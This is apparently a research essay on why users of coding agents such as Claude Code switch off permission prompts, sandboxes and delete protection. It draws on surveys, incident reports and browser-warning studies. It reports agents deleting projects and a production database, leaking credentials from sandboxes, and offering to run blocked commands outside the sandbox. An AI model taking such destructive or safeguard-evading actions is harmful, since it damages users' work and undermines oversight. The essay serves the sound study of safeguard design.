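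Kapner and colleagues found that broad rules were much rarer in configurations that developers share with others. Of 2,660 public repositories with set-ups for coding agents, 2.5 percent had settings that gave agents broad permission to run commands. The share was 12.6 percent among the 533 that contained settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points), but some of those had no list of allowed commands, which lowers the figure. Developers may also take more care with files that colleagues will use. UpGuard's sample could be biased in the other direction, because it consists of personal files that developers normally keep out of shared repositories, and those who published them may be less careful than most.

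Anthropic reports that the share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At a share of 49.5 percent, growth of one point a week requires only about 2 percent of the users without a rule to write their first one each week, if we ignore new users. Few people seem to delete rules. UpGuard observes that a broad rule stays in the settings once someone has added it, and Wang and colleagues describe how each "always allow" click widens an agent's permissions while nothing narrows them again. The share would therefore rise even if people wrote new rules at a constant or slowly falling rate, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that users were becoming more impatient.

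### Reasons that users give

Anthropic says in its description of how it built auto mode that many users write blanket rules "for convenience". According to its March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, so users couldn't start a large task and walk away, and some developers bypassed the checks. Anthropic was introducing a product that solves this problem, but the reasoning is sound, because if someone leaves the agent to work overnight, a single unanswered request can waste the night.

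Asking less often may not help such users much. If 0.8 percent of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's autonomy study, and the agent asks only about those, fewer than 2 percent of runs with 500 actions would finish without a question. To replace bypass mode for overnight work, an agent would have to postpone the question and work on something else, or find a way to finish without the risky step.

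Salerno and colleagues provide the best independent evidence of motive. They held 18 interviews between June and August 2026, most lasting 30 to 45 minutes. They recruited people with varied roles and experience through professional contacts, and stopped when new interviews no longer raised new themes. Thirteen participants came from companies with more than 500 employees. The researchers then based a survey on the findings and distributed it through their contacts, the interviewees and social media.

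One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster", and sometimes goes straight to bypass mode. Another said there was no way to go through all the requests. The burden is clearly a reason for some people to switch safeguards off. Others evidently tolerate it, since 22.4 percent of survey respondents refuse to give blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. More than half (56.1 percent) wanted finer control over what an agent may do. Some users may choose a very broad permission because the product offers nothing between that and constant questions.

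Salerno and colleagues do not report how many respondents use bypass mode, or why they use it. Their respondents were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers acknowledge that people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. A larger survey could ask how often people select "Always Allow" simply to make the prompt stop appearing, a question used in the screening form for the 16-participant study *Options, Not Clicks* (2026).

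Researchers also disagree about whether allow-rules add to the problem or relieve it. Wang and colleagues regard them as a gradual loss of protection. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) argues that an agent should save a user's "always allow" choices between sessions, because people who have to approve the same operations every day end up approving everything automatically. Both could be true, because a lasting rule for a code formatter removes many pointless requests and gives up almost no protection, while a lasting rule for Python gives up most of it. Neither work offers data on whether people with narrow rules are less likely to turn to bypass mode later.

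### Trust, defaults, deadlines and disposable machines

People can also switch off the requests because they have come to trust the agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they were more likely to grant permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor, and 31.8 percent said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Trust and fatigue are hard to tell apart in usage records, since both grow as people use an agent more. The difference matters for design because making fewer requests should keep fatigued users from switching them off, but may not stop users who trust the agent from doing so.

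Existing habits and preferences explain part of the figures. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users of Claude Code went without manual approval about half as often as the most experienced users, before they had much time to tire of its requests (though they may have tired of another agent's). Long exposure to those requests can therefore account for only about half of the experienced users' rate. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users who wanted it to work more independently from the start and later learned how to change the setting.

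Deadlines make people careless for a while. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything". This is partly due to the burden of reading requests, because twenty seconds matter more when time is short. But a broad rule that a user writes on the day of a deadline will probably still be in place a month later, when she has time to read requests again.

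Bypassing permission requests is the right choice in some environments. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments where Claude Code can't do damage, such as a container, a closed-off workspace that the user can delete and recreate. Suppose rebuilding the container takes a person five minutes, worth $5 at $60 an hour, and 1 action in 1,000 would ruin it. If the user catches 90 percent of those actions, each request saves less than half a cent but costs about 33 cents to answer, over 70 times as much.

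The calculation changes if the container holds a working password for a company's cloud account. Deleting the container doesn't recover a leaked password, and Zhong and colleagues' reports include cases of agents leaking credentials from inside a sandbox. If 1 action in 10,000 would leak the password and cause a $10,000 loss, the same user saves 90 cents per request, and asking is worthwhile again.

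In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2 percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions that started in bypass mode ran in one. The 25 percent would suggest sensible practice if most of them did, but it would be cause for concern if most ran on people's ordinary machines.

### What 290 reports of damage can show

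Reports collected by Zhong and colleagues link disabled safeguards to actual damage. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Users filed 205 of them as GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

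The researchers classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. To identify causes, they labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290. They compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined their definitions.

Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 percent. Zhong and colleagues say that these users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. That is plausible, but a report about deleted files may include the agent's mode without the user's reason for choosing it. Their explanation of why users turn off sandboxes is more convincing. In 41 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or stopped a project from building, and the agent then offered to run the command outside.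 Zhong and colleagues say that repeated offers of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

A single obstacle can be enough to make a user switch a safeguard off. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. The safeguard had blocked a specific job, which is a different problem from a user growing tired of requests. An exception limited to the duplicate files would have allowed the clean-up and kept the rest of the project protected.

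The 290 reports cover only failures, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of damage in bypass mode. The similarity between the 28 percent and Anthropic's finding that 25 percent of sessions start in bypass mode is weak evidence that bypass mode is hardly more dangerous than manual approval. Anthropic's figure describes one product in one month, and sessions in bypass mode may be longer. If they contained three times as many actions as other sessions, they would account for half of all actions and only 28 percent of the reports, and bypass mode would look safer than approval. Reporting can also distort the comparison, because people who switched off a safeguard may be reluctant to say so in public, or they may have a more dramatic story to tell.

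### How much protection users give up

The harm from switching a safeguard off depends on what the safeguard would have caught. If a confirmation request had appeared before the damage in all 80 reports, users as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have stopped about 11 cases. Users as attentive as those who approved every action in Yan's study would have stopped about 48. (Some of the 80 describe a weakness and not actual damage, so these numbers only illustrate the range.)

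This complicates the argument that caution defeats itself. The less attention fatigued people pay to approval requests, the less protection they lose by turning them off. For someone who approves everything by habit, bypass mode mainly removes the delay. It may still increase the harm somewhat, because a person who has to click is at least present and might stop the agent after its first mistake. People who would have read the requests lose far more protection, as do people who turn off a safeguard that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a sandbox or delete protection.

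An automated reviewer is another safeguard of this kind. In the Trajectory Labs test, planted attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than three times as often without a reviewer, but removing it made almost no difference for the latest Claude models. The test provides little evidence about agents that delete the wrong files by mistake, which is the more common problem in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

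### What organisations can forbid

At a company, engineers have to answer an agent's permission requests, but the company bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a customer database. Managers therefore have reason to forbid settings that engineers would choose for themselves. In Claude Code, they can disable bypass mode, which skips these requests, through managed settings that users can't override.

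Anthropic published accounts from three companies that use auto mode, and each describes a different response to the burden. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated watching for approval prompts, but the company thought skipping them was too dangerous for security and legal reasons. An engineer began building a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack, but he dropped the project when auto mode appeared.

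Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, had maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Its platform engineering manager called this tedious, partly because Claude Code kept rejecting commands joined together. The company later used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The manager also configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

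The third company, Gusto, is the only one that Anthropic describes as having had a problem with bypass mode, and Anthropic's two articles from the same day give different accounts of it. One says that permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The other says that fatigue slowed the team down, and calls the move to auto mode a proactive security upgrade. A Gusto engineer quoted in the second article wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, and he still checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. Neither article says how many people at Gusto had used bypass mode.

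Anthropic chose these companies to promote auto mode, so a company that tried it and went back to manual approval would be unlikely to appear among them. The accounts are still useful examples of what can happen when managers refuse to allow bypass mode. At Nuro, the pressure led to a better safeguard, but it could equally have led engineers to approve everything by habit.

A ban on bypass mode also leaves users other ways to avoid approval requests. An employee under manual approval can set a rule that allows every Python program, which has much the same effect. Auto mode suspends such rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company that forbids both bypass mode and auto mode would therefore need to control broad allow-rules as well.

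Organisations can weaken their own safeguards too. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a paper on who is responsible for what in software development with agents, identifies 15 mechanisms in vendors' products that force a person or an agent to follow a rule. The vendors' own documentation describes 13 of them as optional or provides a way around them. GitHub's branch protection, for instance, doesn't restrict administrators by default. When a rule about who may submit changes stops GitHub's agent from updating a pull request, GitHub suggests exempting the agent from the rules. An organisation can therefore easily remove a safeguard that gets in an agent's way, but the paper's findings don't show how many have done so.

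Serious damage can also occur without anyone switching a safeguard off. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to an overly permissive sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Fewer confirmation requests would not have prevented the deletion.

### What browser warnings suggest about reducing overrides

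Browser makers have spent longer than agent developers studying how to keep people from overriding safeguards. Wang and colleagues compare agents' requests for approval to SSL warnings, and state that users click through more than 90 percent of SSL warnings without reading them. Akhawe and Felt recorded lower click-through rates in the field, and the rate for Firefox was less than half the rate for Chrome. Frequent overriding is therefore not inevitable, and the safeguard's design probably affects it.

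Chrome's redesigned SSL warning led more users to choose the safe option, although the redesign didn't make warnings less frequent. Firefox blocked malicious advertisements but still showed the page, so users had no reason to override the block. An agent can do something similar by staging a deletion, or replacing it with a reversible step, so that the user can finish the job with the safeguard on.

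Browsers also limit how much protection a person gives up at once, since someone who dismisses a warning about one site still gets a warning about the next. Bypass mode is closer to turning off every warning on every site. The user who disabled Cursor's delete protection needed an exception for one task, and a setting that expired when the task was done might have saved the project. The comparison is imperfect because most websites trigger no warning. An agent that interrupts routine work dozens of times a day gives people a much stronger reason to look for a way to turn the interruptions off.

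### An experiment that could show cause

A company could test whether frequent approval requests make people switch safeguards off by randomly giving some users an agent that often asks about harmless actions and others one that seldom does. Both agents would use the same model and treat dangerous actions the same way. Researchers would then count how many people in each group wrote a broad allow-rule or started sessions in bypass mode over the next two months. If the true shares were 25 and 20 percent, they would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, which a company with many users could easily recruit.

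A third group could receive just as many requests from an agent that carries on with other work while it waits. If these people switched off fewer safeguards than the group whose agent stops, delay would be part of the reason people switch safeguards off. If they switched off just as many, the demand on their attention would probably matter more than the delay.

Yan's experiment shows that researchers can randomly assign people to permission schemes, although it measured how much overreach people blocked, not which settings they chose later. After exclusions, the initial randomised sample had 34 people who approved every action and 44 with automated review, but only 16 who set rules in advance. If the groups started at similar sizes, the third lost many more people than the others, and those who remained may have been unusual. A trial of request frequency could have a similar problem, because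 people who dislike frequent requests might stop using the agent altogether. Researchers would have to follow everyone they assigned, including those who leave.

Anthropic may already have the data for a weaker test, because auto mode became the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans while large organisations and API users still had to opt in. If permission requests drive people to bypass mode, the share of sessions starting in bypass mode should have fallen on those three plans compared with the others. However, people who had already chosen bypass mode kept it, and some of them saw a one-time message asking whether they wanted to switch, which could cause a fall by itself. New users would give a clearer result because they had no earlier setting to keep. Counting the allow-rules in existing settings files would be misleading, because auto mode leaves the files unchanged even when it ignores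 the broadest rules in them.
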